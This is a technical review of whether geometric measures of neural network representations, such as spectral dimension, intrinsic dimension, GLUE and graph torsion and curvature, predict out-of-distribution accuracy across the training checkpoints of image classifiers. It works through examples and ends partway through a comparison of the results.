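# Do geometric measures of neural representations predict out-of-distribution accuracy across training checkpoints?

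## Representations, distribution shift and how the studies are built

A neural network classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, and the last layer gives a score for every class. The *representation* of an input at a given layer is the list of numbers, or vector of activations, that the layer produces. Researchers usually study the penultimate layer because the class scores are computed from it in a single linear step, with one weighted sum per class. A thousand photographs of cats become a thousand points in a space of perhaps several hundred dimensions. Those points can be tightly clustered or spread out, and they can vary in many directions or in few. A *geometric measure* is a number that summarises some property of this kind.

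Several groups have tried to use such numbers as a warning sign, computing them on data like the training data and checking whether they predict accuracy on a different kind of data. *In-distribution accuracy* is accuracy on held-out data drawn from the same distribution as the training data. *Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy* is accuracy on data that differ systematically from the training data. This difference is called *distribution shift*.

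The networks under comparison are often *checkpoints*, copies of a network's weights saved during training. The weights are the parameters that determine what each layer computes, and training adjusts them a little at a time over many passes through the training data. Each checkpoint is a complete working network. In *TopoGeoScore*, Hazratian, Zia and Nguyen (2026) saved one every ten epochs (passes through the data), which gave them 21 versions of a single image classifier. Engineers then have to choose a checkpoint, and by default they use in-distribution accuracy.

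### Why equal accuracy can hide different networks

Ordinary test accuracy can be a poor guide to accuracy under distribution shift. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained ResNet-50 fifty times on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test images the networks averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Ordinary accuracy was almost no help in predicting which networks would do better on corrupted images. For each type of corruption, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on the corrupted images included zero. This is partly because the networks'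 ordinary accuracies differed by only about as much as random error would produce.

D'Amour and colleagues call the cause *underspecification*. The training data leave many solutions that do equally well on held-out familiar data, and the training procedure returns one of them more or less arbitrarily. They contrast this with a structural conflict, where the training data reward the wrong cue, as when a skin-lesion classifier learns to rely on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. A structural conflict should give every identically trained network the same defect, whereas underspecification gives them different ones.

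The same pattern is starker in language models. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, 100 times (that is, trained it further on a specific task) to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% in-distribution. But accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2% on pairs that only swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the copies that did relatively well on a related set of test sentences used syntactic features, while the others used something close to a bag of words, which ignores word order.

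If two networks reach the same answers on familiar data in different ways, their representations of that data may well differ, and a suitable geometric measure might detect a difference that accuracy on that data does not show. This is why geometric measures might help predict out-of-distribution accuracy.

### Kinds of shift

"Out-of-distribution" covers several different kinds of test, and the findings on geometry depend on which one the researchers used. Most of the image studies start from CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all small colour pictures in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck.

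**Corruption shift** keeps the classes and degrades the images. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) defined 15 corruption types, from noise and blur to snow, fog and JPEG compression, each at five severities, plus four extra types. They applied the corruptions to ImageNet and also released a CIFAR-10 version, CIFAR-10-C. The corruptions are meant only for testing, and they discourage training on them. These tests measure average performance on corruptions that don't depend on the network being tested, whereas adversarial tests look for the worst small change to an image.

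Every corrupted image here is an altered copy of one in the ordinary test set, so a network that does better on clean images is likely to do better on corrupted ones too. Hendrycks and Dietterich noticed this and also computed a relative score, which measures how much accuracy a network loses under corruption. From AlexNet, an early deep network, to the much more accurate ResNets, accuracy on corrupted images improved a good deal, but the relative score barely did. The studies of geometry discussed below correlate their measures with plain OOD accuracy. A measure could correlate well with OOD accuracy by tracking general competence, even if it doesn't predict how much accuracy a network loses under corruption.

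**Re-collected test sets** try not to shift anything. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018), in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, went back to the larger image collection from which CIFAR-10 came, matched the keywords within each class, followed the original labelling instructions and assembled about 2,000 new images, now known as CIFAR-10.1. Thirty existing models all lost accuracy; widely used ones fell from about 93% to about 85%. The order of the models hardly changed, however. In a follow-up that also covered ImageNet, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, fitted a straight line to the CIFAR-10 results:

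new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7 (in percent)

A model that scores 93% on the old test set should score about 84.5% on the new one, and a model at 95% should score about 87.9%. The paper attributes the drop to slightly harder images. Overfitting to the old test set is an unlikely explanation, because later models had more opportunity to overfit but lost less accuracy. In-distribution accuracy is already an excellent predictor on this benchmark across a wide range of models, so a geometric measure has to be judged against it. With only 2,000 images in the new set, the 95% interval around an accuracy of 90% runs from 88.6% to 91.3%, so the order of checkpoints a few tenths of a point apart is partly due to chance.

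**New-class shift** changes the classes themselves. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-100, which has 100 other classes. A ten-class network has no outputs for these classes, so the researchers used a *linear probe*, which Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* to inspect the layers of a network. The experimenter freezes the network, collects its representations of labelled images from the new classes, and trains a new linear classifier on those representations alone. The score is the classifier's accuracy on further images of the new classes. It measures how easily a linear classifier can separate the new classes in the old representation, given some labelled examples, rather than how accurate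 the original network is on its own.

Chou and colleagues tested both new classes and corrupted images. For new classes, several geometric measures predicted accuracy well, while in-distribution accuracy predicted it poorly. For corrupted images, in-distribution accuracy was the best predictor, though it was not reliable in every case. A plausible reason is that a network trained on ten classes can discard the differences within each class. Recognising a blurred cat as a cat does not require those differences, but separating new classes with a probe may.

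### The usual recipe

Hazratian and Zia (2026), in *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, give a clear example of how such a study goes.

1. Train a network, here a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and save checkpoints at regular intervals.
2. Run familiar images through each checkpoint and record the representations. Hazratian and Zia take equal numbers of images per class and rescale every vector to length one, so that sheer size plays no part.
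3. Compute the geometric measure. Each checkpoint now has one number.
4. Score each checkpoint on shifted data: CIFAR-10.1, a similar set called CIFAR-10.2, and CIFAR-10-C.
5. Correlate the two columns of numbers.

Only step 4 uses the shifted data, to check the prediction. Chou and colleagues followed much the same steps but compared finished networks instead of checkpoints. They varied the architecture, optimiser, learning rate, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and random seed, and included only networks with more than 99% training accuracy and 88% to 95% test accuracy.

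### Three correlation coefficients

All three coefficients in common use run from −1 to 1, and for some measures lower is better, so a value near −1 can be as good a result as one near 1. They can disagree noticeably. Take five invented checkpoints:

| Epoch | Measure | OOD accuracy | Rank of measure | Rank of accuracy | Squared rank difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.0 | 60% | 5 | 1 | 16 |
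| 50 | 6.0 | 75% | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 80% | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 150 | 5.5 | 82% | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 200 | 4.0 | 81% | 1 | 4 | 9 |

*Pearson's r* measures how closely the points follow a straight line. It is the sum over checkpoints of (the measure's deviation from its average × accuracy's deviation from its average), divided by the square root of (the sum of squared deviations of the measure × the sum of squared deviations of accuracy). Here r = −65.2 / √(14.2 × 333.2) ≈ −0.95.

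*Spearman's ρ* is Pearson's r computed on ranks, so it depends only on the order of the values. Without ties, it reduces to ρ = 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared rank differences and n is the number of checkpoints. The last column adds up to S = 34, so ρ = 1 − 204/120 = −0.7.

*Kendall's τ* is the number of checkpoint pairs that have the same order in both columns, minus the number that have opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. Of the ten pairs here, two agree and eight disagree, so τ = −0.6.

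Pearson's r is so strong mainly because epoch 10 lies far from the rest in both columns. Among the last three checkpoints, the only ones anyone would consider using, Spearman's ρ is +0.5, which has the wrong sign. With only five points, a measure unrelated to accuracy would still produce a ρ of 0.9 or stronger, in either direction, about 8% of the time by chance. Hazratian and Zia report Spearman's ρ, with Kendall's τ in an appendix, whereas Chou and colleagues report Pearson's r, so it is unwise to compare their coefficients directly.

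### Three questions behind one number

Suppose a study reports a strong correlation between some measure and OOD accuracy. A reader could take it as an answer to any of these:

- Does the measure track accuracy from checkpoint to checkpoint within a training run?
- Does it put different models in the right order?
- Would accuracy change if someone changed the geometry?

Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. The correlation between a measure and accuracy can even have one sign within a training run and the opposite sign across finished models. Chou and colleagues note that untrained networks have very high manifold dimension (roughly, each class's representations vary in many directions) and generalise badly. Among their finished networks, however, higher dimension went with better accuracy on new classes. A researcher who followed one run from its random start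 could therefore see dimension fall while accuracy rose and conclude that low dimension is good, the opposite of what a comparison of the finished networks would suggest.

Hazratian and Zia standardise their combined score within each run and intend it for comparing checkpoints of that run, not unrelated models. The later work with Nguyen again focuses on a single run, with 21 checkpoints. It also compares two small sets of separately trained models: five public variants of one image network and five language models. Hazratian and colleagues treat these comparisons as supporting evidence only, which seems right because a pattern across five points can arise by chance.

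A correlation between geometry and accuracy does not show whether changing the geometry would change accuracy. An experiment on a different kind of internal signal shows that a signal can predict a behavior without causing it. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small language-style networks (Transformers) on synthetic tasks where several rules all give perfect in-distribution accuracy. They predicted which rule each network would follow on unfamiliar inputs from its attention patterns, which record how strongly the network weighs each part of its input. When they disabled the components behind those patterns, they found that in some cases the patterns suppressed the same rule they had predicted. Hazratian and Zia describe the analysis of their own measures as "diagnostic rather than causal", and Chou and colleagues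 leave interventions on theirs to future work.

### Choosing before the shift arrives

A correlation that is only diagnostic could still be very useful. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a classifier that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, and compared how well the predicted probabilities of two copies matched the true rates of disease. The two were nearly identical on the four camera types used in training but differed markedly on a fifth type that was not. If a clinic must choose a copy now but will buy the fifth type of camera next year, a measure that correlates with accuracy on new cameras could help it choose.

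Many existing methods estimate accuracy under shift from unlabelled new images, for instance by measuring how confident the network is on them. A *source-only diagnostic* uses no data from the shifted distribution, labelled or unlabelled. Hazratian and colleagues work under this restriction, using only labelled familiar data. They acknowledge that some shifts leave no measurable trace in the representations of that data, so two networks may respond identically to every familiar image and still behave differently on images from the new camera.

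A source-only measure is also limited because it gives each checkpoint one score for all shifts. The best checkpoint can depend on the shift, so one ranking can't always put the best one first. In Hazratian and Zia's run, the checkpoint from epoch 199 was best on CIFAR-10.1, but the one from epoch 40 was best on Tiny-ImageNet-C, which consists of corrupted images from another collection.

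## The geometric measures and what theory says about them

Two reasonable definitions of "dimension" can rank the same two networks in opposite orders, so the choice of geometric measure matters. *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) sorts the measures that need no labels into three families. Spectral measures use the variance in each direction, relational measures compare pairs of points, and manifold measures use only the distances to close neighbours. Other measures use the class labels of the familiar data, either to measure how separable the classes are or to build a graph within each class.

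### Spectral measures

Principal component analysis finds the direction in which a cloud of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. The variances along these directions are the eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … of the covariance matrix, and the full list is called the *spectrum*. The spectrum is flat for a round cloud and steep for a cigar-shaped one.

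The *participation ratio* is

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

If k directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the participation ratio is k. Chou and colleagues compute it for each class and average the results.

Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, use an entropy instead. They divide each singular value σᵢ of the matrix of representations by the sum of all of them, which gives shares pᵢ, and then

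RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

For centred data the singular values are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues, so RankMe gives weak directions more weight than the participation ratio does. Two cruder counts are NE Sum, which is the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue, and numerical rank, which is the number of eigenvalues at least a thousandth as large as the largest.

| Eigenvalues | Participation ratio | RankMe | NE Sum | Numerical rank |
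|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4, 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 2.83 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1, 1, 0.1, 0 | 2.19 | 2.71 | 2.1 | 3 |

For the second row, the participation ratio is 6² / 18 = 2. The square roots are 2, 1, 1 and 0, and their shares of the total are ½, ¼, ¼ and 0. RankMe is the exponential of the entropy of these shares, which is 2.83. The third cloud has a higher participation ratio than the second but a lower RankMe.

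The theoretical case for high rank is about linear probes. A probe multiplies the representations by a matrix, which cannot create new directions. If the representations span R directions, the probe's outputs therefore span at most R + 1, with the extra one coming from the constant term. Garrido and colleagues combine this with a classical bound on how well a low-rank matrix can approximate another. For example, if 100 equally common new classes are coded as 100 columns of zeros and ones, a probe on a ten-dimensional representation must leave at least 89% of the targets' total squared size unexplained. Garrido and colleagues also use Cover's theorem, by which randomly labelled points are more likely to be linearly separable in more dimensions. They conclude that the best training accuracy a probe can reach rises with rank and levels off once the rank exceeds the number of classes.

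So higher rank should mean better accuracy under new-class shift. But the argument relies on squared error, which does not determine accuracy. For example, a hundred tight clusters spaced around a circle occupy only two dimensions, yet a straight line can separate any one of them from all the others. The argument also concerns training accuracy, and Garrido and colleagues needed experiments to extend it to test accuracy on other datasets. They regard high rank as necessary but not sufficient, and advise comparing only runs of the same training method. Arputharaj and colleagues point out that effective rank counts every high-variance direction, including those that carry no information about the classes. For corruption shift on CIFAR-10, the argument gives very little reason to expect higher rank to help, since there are only ten classes and the benefit levels off at about ten directions.

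The two groups also apply RankMe to different outputs. Garrido and colleagues trained networks without labels and computed RankMe on the output of the projector, an extra module used during such training and then discarded. Arputharaj and colleagues compute it on the representation itself, because public models rarely come with their projectors.

A third spectral measure, now known as *α-ReQ*, describes how fast the spectrum falls. Ghosh, Mondal and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning*, fit the power law

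λⱼ ∝ j^(−α)

To estimate α, one fits a straight line to the spectrum on logarithmic axes and reverses the sign of its slope. Eigenvalues of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 give α = 1, eigenvalues of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16 give α = 2, and a flat spectrum gives α = 0. Arputharaj and colleagues warn that the slope depends on which part of the spectrum one fits. A spectrum such as 4, 1, 1, 0 does not fit a power law, because zero has no logarithm.

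Ghosh and colleagues argue that α should be close to 1, based on two theorems about representations with infinitely many dimensions. Stringer and colleagues proved that if the total variance is finite and similar inputs get similar representations, the eigenvalues must fall faster than 1/n. Bartlett and colleagues studied linear regression that fits its training data perfectly, including the noise. They proved that, among power-law spectra (with a logarithmic correction), such a regression still predicts well only if the eigenvalues fall barely faster than 1/n. Recordings from the visual cortex of mice also show a spectrum close to 1/n, which was part of the original motivation.

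Neither theorem constrains a real network, such as one with 512 dimensions. A finite list of eigenvalues always has a finite sum, and Ghosh and colleagues note that the regression result allows many other spectra in finite dimensions, including power laws with α above 1. Neither theorem accounts for distribution shift. Even if the theory did apply, accuracy should peak at α = 1, so α and accuracy should correlate negatively across networks that all have α above 1 and positively across networks that all have α below 1.

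### Intrinsic dimension

Spectral measures describe the flat space that a cloud fills, and a curved cloud can fill many flat dimensions while being very simple. Take the closed curve whose points are

(cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos 10t, sin 10t)

A single number, t, is enough to locate a point on the curve, so its *intrinsic dimension* is 1. But over a full circuit all 20 coordinates have the same variance and no two are correlated, so the participation ratio and RankMe are both 20.

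*TwoNN*, by Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, estimates this number from each point's two nearest neighbours. Let r₁ and r₂ be the distances to the nearest and second-nearest neighbour, and let μ = r₂ / r₁. In d dimensions the volume within distance r of a point grows as r^d. If the density of points is roughly constant over that small region, the fraction of points with a ratio below μ is

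F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−d), and therefore d = −log(1 − F(μ)) / log μ

The density cancels out, which is the method's main attraction. Facco and colleagues sort the observed ratios, use each ratio's position in the list to estimate F, and fit a straight line through the origin whose slope is d. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) gives a shortcut that sets F to one half, so that μ is the median ratio and d = log 2 / log μ. A median ratio of 2 gives d = 1, 1.41 gives d = 2, and 1.07 gives d ≈ 10, so in high dimensions the second neighbour is only slightly farther away than the first.

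On 2,500 points from a "Swiss roll", a flat sheet rolled up in three-dimensional space, the full method gave 2.01. It is more fragile elsewhere:

- **Scale.** Facco and colleagues took a flat sheet and added slight noise in 20 directions. With about 1,000 points the estimate was 2, but it rose with more points, because the neighbours came so close that noise dominated the distances between them. Checkpoints should therefore be compared on the same number of images.
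- **Outliers.** A heavy-tailed cloud in 20 dimensions gave 6.05. After they discarded the largest tenth of the ratios it gave 22.16.
- **Regular spacing.** Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026), in *IDEST*, placed up to 200 points evenly along a helix, where both neighbours are almost equally far away. Then log μ is close to zero and the estimate diverges.

Mordacq and colleagues instead use the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the points. Its length grows with the number of points n as n^((d−1)/d). If four times as many points make the tree twice as long, the exponent is ½ and d = 2.

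Theory suggests that a lower intrinsic dimension, d, should reduce test error. Mordacq and colleagues cite a result by Konz and Mazurowski that if a classifier fits all N training points perfectly, its test error scales at worst as N^(−1/d). A test point is typically about N^(−1/d) from its nearest training point, so when d is low there is usually a similar example nearby. With 50,000 training images, this factor is 0.34 for d = 10 and 0.58 for d = 20. But the result is an upper bound with unknown constants, and it assumes that the test images come from the same distribution as the training images. A corrupted image can be far from every training image even when d is low.

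The argument for many dimensions and the argument for few are compatible because they concern different quantities. Like the curve above, a representation can spread over many directions overall and still have few degrees of freedom locally.

### GLUE: dimension weighted by the task

None of these measures accounts for which points matter for telling the classes apart. Chou and colleagues therefore use a framework called *GLUE* (Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency). It starts from the class manifolds, here the cloud of each class's points with the gaps between them filled in. When all the manifolds are projected onto a random subspace of N′ dimensions, well-separated classes usually stay separable by a flat boundary even if N′ is small, but barely separated ones overlap unless N′ is larger. The *critical dimension* N_crit is the smallest N′ at which the classes stay separable with probability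 at least one half.

The calculation draws many random directions and finds, for each one, the point in every class manifold that matters most for the separation. These *anchor points* play the same role as the support vectors of a support vector machine, the few examples that fix the position of the boundary. Each anchor point is then split into the average anchor point of its class (the centre) and a deviation from it. Three quantities follow:

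- The **GLUE effective dimension** D is roughly the number of directions in which the anchor points deviate.
- The **effective radius** R is the size of the deviations relative to the centres.
- The **effective utility** Ψ lies between 0 and 1, and is low when a network has squeezed its classes more than separating them required.

They combine as

N_crit = P · D / (Ψ · (1 + R⁻²))

where P is the number of classes. Chou and colleagues analyse the classes in pairs, so P = 2. With D = 10, R = 1 and Ψ = 0.8, the critical dimension is 20 / 1.6 = 12.5. Halving D brings it down to 6.25, and halving R instead brings it down to 5.

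The formula follows from one substantial result and the way GLUE defines D, R and Ψ. For a random direction t, let a be the squared length of t's projection onto the space spanned by the anchor points, and let b be the squared length of its projection onto the space spanned by the deviations alone. Let c be a reduced version of b, with the size of the centres added to its denominator. The substantial result is that N_crit equals the average of a. GLUE defines D as the average of b divided by P, R² as the average of c divided by the average of b − c, and Ψ as the average of c divided by the average of a. Substituting these definitions into the formula gives back the average of a.

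GLUE theory concerns the familiar classes, for which a smaller D is better. For new classes, Chou and colleagues expect higher D and higher Ψ to go with better accuracy. They argue that a low D means the network relies on few features, and that a low Ψ means it has discarded variation without gaining separability. Their example is a network that recognises cows by the grass around them, which does well on typical photographs but fails on a cow on a beach. This interpretation is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the formula, and Chou and colleagues leave a firmer theoretical basis to future work.

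### Class spread and neural collapse

In the extreme case every image of a class has the same representation. Networks tend towards this state, known as *neural collapse*, late in training. The usual measure is

NC1 = (1/P) · trace(Σ_W Σ_B†)

Here Σ_W is the covariance within classes, Σ_B is the covariance of the class averages, and † denotes a pseudo-inverse, which ignores directions where the class averages barely differ. Lower values of NC1 mean more collapse. In one dimension, NC1 is based on a ratio of variances. Two classes with averages at −2 and +2 have a between-class variance of 4. If the variance within each class is 1, NC1 is ½ × 1/4 = 0.125. Shrinking the within-class variance to 0.25 lowers NC1 to about 0.03.

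The expected sign of the correlation between NC1 and out-of-distribution accuracy depends on the shift. Under corruption shift, tight, widely separated classes leave more room for error, so a low NC1 should help. Under new-class shift, a collapsed network may have discarded differences that a probe needs. The earlier results that Chou and colleagues review also conflict. Galanti and colleagues found that collapse can carry over to new classes if a network trains on enough classes with enough examples, while Zhu and colleagues found that encouraging diverse, uncorrelated features improved accuracy under shift.

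### Graphs inside each class

Hazratian and Zia turn each class into a graph. Two images are linked if each is among the other's k nearest neighbours. With k = 1 and points at 0, 1 and 3 on a line, the first two are linked. The third has the second as its nearest neighbour, but not the other way round, so it gets no link. Each link has a weight

w_ij = exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² / (σᵢσⱼ))

where zᵢ is the representation of image i and σᵢ is the distance from it to its k-th neighbour. In the later work with Nguyen, Hazratian and colleagues use 100 images per class and k = 10.

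**The torsion proxy** comes from the graph's normalised Laplacian, L = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2). Here W holds the weights and D is now a diagonal matrix of degrees, a point's degree being the total weight of its links. The torsion proxy is the sum of the logarithms of L's non-zero eigenvalues, or equivalently the logarithm of their product. For a connected graph, Hazratian and colleagues show that

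product = (sum of degrees) × (weighted number of spanning trees) / (product of degrees)

A spanning tree is a set of links that joins all the points without forming a loop. Three points in a chain, with link weights of 1, have degrees 1, 2 and 1 and one spanning tree. The product is 4 × 1 / 2 = 2, and the torsion proxy is log 2 ≈ 0.69. Closing the chain into a triangle raises the product to 6 × 3 / 8 = 2.25 and the torsion proxy to log 2.25 ≈ 0.81.

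Hazratian and Zia predict that lower torsion goes with better OOD accuracy. They read high torsion as a sign of a tangled class with many loops and "unstable pathways". The triangle fits this reading, but other small graphs do not. Take two pairs of points, with a weight of 1 inside each pair and a bridge of weight w between the pairs:

| Bridge weight w | Torsion proxy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | −3.23 |
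| 0 (no bridge) | 1.39 |

Torsion is very low when the bridge is nearly broken and the class has almost split in two. When the bridge disappears, an eigenvalue becomes exactly zero and drops out of the sum, so torsion jumps. Low torsion can therefore mean that a class is coherent or that it is about to fragment. In a test of different settings, Hazratian and Zia report second-smallest eigenvalues of about 10⁻¹⁶. These are zero up to rounding error, which indicates that the graphs are in more than one piece. A program that counted such a value as positive would add about −37 to the sum.

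**Ollivier–Ricci curvature** measures how much the neighbourhoods of two linked points overlap. Put one unit of mass on the neighbours of point u, in proportion to the weights, and do the same for v. W₁ is the least work (mass times distance) needed to turn the first arrangement into the second, and

κ(u, v) = 1 − W₁ / d(u, v)

where d(u, v) is the distance between the points along the graph. In the triangle, u and v share a neighbour that holds half of each one's mass. Only the other half has to move, by one step, so κ = 0.5. If u and v each have two further neighbours and share none, W₁ is 5/3 and κ is −2/3. Hazratian and Zia expect higher average curvature to go with better OOD accuracy, because a small disturbance is then less likely to carry an image out of its neighbourhood.

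The two predictions can conflict. Both links in the three-point chain have a curvature of 0, so closing the chain into a triangle improves curvature but worsens torsion. Hazratian and Zia combine the two measures in a score called GeoScore, z_τ − z_κ, where lower is better. Each z is the number of standard deviations a checkpoint's value is above the average for its run. They also report the heat trace, Σ exp(−tλᵢ), which summarises the same eigenvalues at a chosen scale t.

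**Persistent homology** links any two points that are closer than a threshold and tracks how clusters and loops change as the threshold grows. Each point starts as its own cluster, and the H₀ lifetime is the sum of the thresholds at which clusters merge. For points at 0, 1 and 3, the mergers come at 1 and 2, so the total is 3, which is also the length of the minimum spanning tree. A loop's H₁ lifetime is the difference between the threshold at which it forms and the threshold at which it is filled. The corners of a square with sides of 1 form a loop at a threshold of 1, and the diagonals fill it at 1.41, so its lifetime is 0.41. Short H₀ lifetimes mean tightly packed classes, so they should go with higher accuracy under corruption shift, for the same reason as a low NC1.

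*TopoGeoScore* adds a topological defect score, z_Ω, built from such summaries of loops and fragments. With Δ = |z_τ + z_κ|, which is large when torsion and curvature disagree, the score is

s = w₁z_τ − w₂z_κ + w₃z_Ω + w₄Δ + w₅z_ΩΔ

and again lower is better. None of the weights may be negative. Hazratian and colleagues fit them without any shifted data, by requiring that the score stay nearly the same when they rotate or slightly disturb the representations and get worse when they shuffle labels or features.

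### Margins and smoothness

Behind the graph measures, and behind the hope that collapse protects against corruption, lies one condition. A network classifies a corrupted image correctly if the corruption moves its representation by less than the distance to the decision boundary:

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ < distance from f(x) to the boundary

where f(x) is the representation of image x and δ is the corruption. Familiar data reveal the right-hand side. The left-hand side depends on images that nobody has yet put through the network. Suppose one network has a margin of 2 and fog moves its representations by 1, while another has a margin of 4 and fog moves its representations by 5. The second has the better geometry on clean images and fails in fog.

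Curvature is meant to stand in for the missing side, on the assumption that a network that treats neighbouring clean images alike will also treat a clean image and its foggy copy alike. That may often be true but need not be, and Hazratian and Zia offer the argument as intuition "rather than a formal guarantee". Hazratian and colleagues later proved that rotating the representations leaves the graph measures unchanged, and that small enough changes in the distances between points alter the measures only slightly. They say explicitly that these stability results do not show that familiar data determine accuracy under arbitrary shifts.

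### No source-only measure can rank models for every shift

A simple example shows that no theorem could. Suppose that in the familiar photographs every cow stands on grass and every camel on sand. One network recognises the animals by shape and another by background, so both are always right on familiar data. One shift scrambles the animals' outlines but keeps the backgrounds. A second shift keeps the animals but replaces the backgrounds with random ones.

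| | Familiar data | Scrambled shapes | Random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape network | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Background network | 100% | 100% | 50% |

One network is more accurate under the first shift, and the other is more accurate under the second. A source-only measure gives each network the same score for both shifts, so whichever network it ranks first, the ranking is wrong for one shift. Using a more elaborate source-only measure or more source photographs would not change this.

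Suppose both networks represent a cow as +1 and a camel as −1. In familiar photographs, shape and background always agree, so the two networks represent each photograph identically. Every measure in this section therefore has the same value for both networks, although their accuracies differ by 50 percentage points under either shift.

A third network might use both cues, with one coordinate for each. The argument for high dimension should favour this kind of network, but its two coordinates always agree on the familiar photographs, so the points lie on a line and the participation ratio over all the photographs is 1, as it is for the other networks. Dimension can reveal the second cue only if the familiar data include exceptions. If 5% of the animals stood on the wrong background, for example, the ratio would rise to 1.10.

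Source-only measures can still be useful despite this argument, because real shifts are not equally likely. If the next shift randomises backgrounds with probability p and scrambles shapes otherwise, the shape network's expected accuracy is 50% + 50% × p, so it is the better choice when p is above one half. A measure that ranks such networks higher will then do well on average. Experiments are needed to test whether any measure ranks the right networks higher for the shifts that occur in practice.

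## Checkpoints from a single training run

Checkpoints from a single training run share the same architecture, training data and random seed, so they are the simplest place to test a geometric measure. In February 2026, Hazratian and Zia published such a test on a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image classifier, which they trained on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way. Hazratian and colleagues extended it in May. They report 21 checkpoints, the last from epoch 199. They test whether geometric measures predict accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, the re-collected test set, and on CIFAR-10-C, the corrupted one.

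Both papers probably use the same training run, because the checkpoints selected using torsion, GeoScore and curvature have identical CIFAR-10.1 accuracies in both (89.75%, 86.25% and 71.25%, respectively). If so, the second paper is not an independent replication, and most of the evidence below comes from one network trained once. Hazratian and Zia report that their main conclusions also hold for a vision transformer, a different type of network, but their correlation tables are for ResNet-18.

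### Torsion against plain statistics

Hazratian and Zia compare their graph measures with three standard statistics. The *feature norm* is the average length of the representation vectors before rescaling. *Anisotropy* is high when a few directions dominate the representations. *CKA* (centred kernel alignment) measures how similar two sets of representations are.

| Measure | Spearman's ρ with OOD accuracy |
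|---|---|
| Anisotropy | +0.93 |
| Feature norm | −0.91 |
| Torsion proxy | −0.88 |
| Heat trace | +0.84 |
| H₀ lifetime | −0.70 |
| Ollivier–Ricci curvature | +0.68 |
| CKA | +0.11 |

Torsion and curvature both correlate with out-of-distribution accuracy in the predicted direction, and torsion's correlation is strong. But two much simpler statistics do at least as well as torsion and clearly better than curvature.

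The differences at the top of the table are too small to show that the feature norm predicts better than torsion. Even if the 21 checkpoints were independent, a 95% interval around torsion's correlation of −0.88 would run from about −0.95 to −0.72, which includes the feature norm's −0.91. Still, these results give torsion no advantage over the feature norm. Hazratian and Zia conclude that their measures capture structure "not reflected by standard similarity or norm-based measures", but in this run that conclusion fits the results for CKA and not those for the feature norm. Their measures also take longer to compute. Building the graphs and computing the measures took 5 to 15 minutes per checkpoint on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, whereas the feature norm is a single average over vectors that the researcher already has.

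Torsion could still carry information that the feature norm lacks, because two measures can each correlate with accuracy at 0.9 but predict it poorly at different checkpoints. Testing this would require predicting accuracy from both measures together, or varying one while holding the other fixed. Neither paper runs such a test with the feature norm.

It is also hard to see why shorter vectors would make a network more robust, especially since the graphs use only their directions. The correlation more likely arises because the feature norm falls steadily during training while accuracy rises. The same explanation might apply to torsion.

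### What the learned score adds

TopoGeoScore, the combination with learned weights, reached ρ = −0.945 on CIFAR-10.1, compared with −0.913 for torsion alone and −0.588 for GeoScore. Hazratian and colleagues emphasise the improvement over GeoScore, but torsion alone is the stronger baseline.

The differences are easier to judge as errors in rank. With 21 checkpoints, Spearman's ρ is 1 − S/1540, where S is the sum of the squared rank differences (after reversing the order for measures where lower is better). The square root of S/21 is the typical distance between a checkpoint's place in the measure's ranking and its place in the ranking by out-of-distribution accuracy.

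| Score | ρ on CIFAR-10.1 | Typical error in rank |
|---|---|---|
| TopoGeoScore | −0.945 | 2.0 places |
| Torsion alone | −0.913 | 2.5 places |
| Torsion, curvature and topology, fixed weights | −0.904 | 2.7 places |
| GeoScore | −0.588 | 5.5 places |
| Curvature alone | +0.527 | 5.9 places |
| Random order | 0 | 8.6 places |

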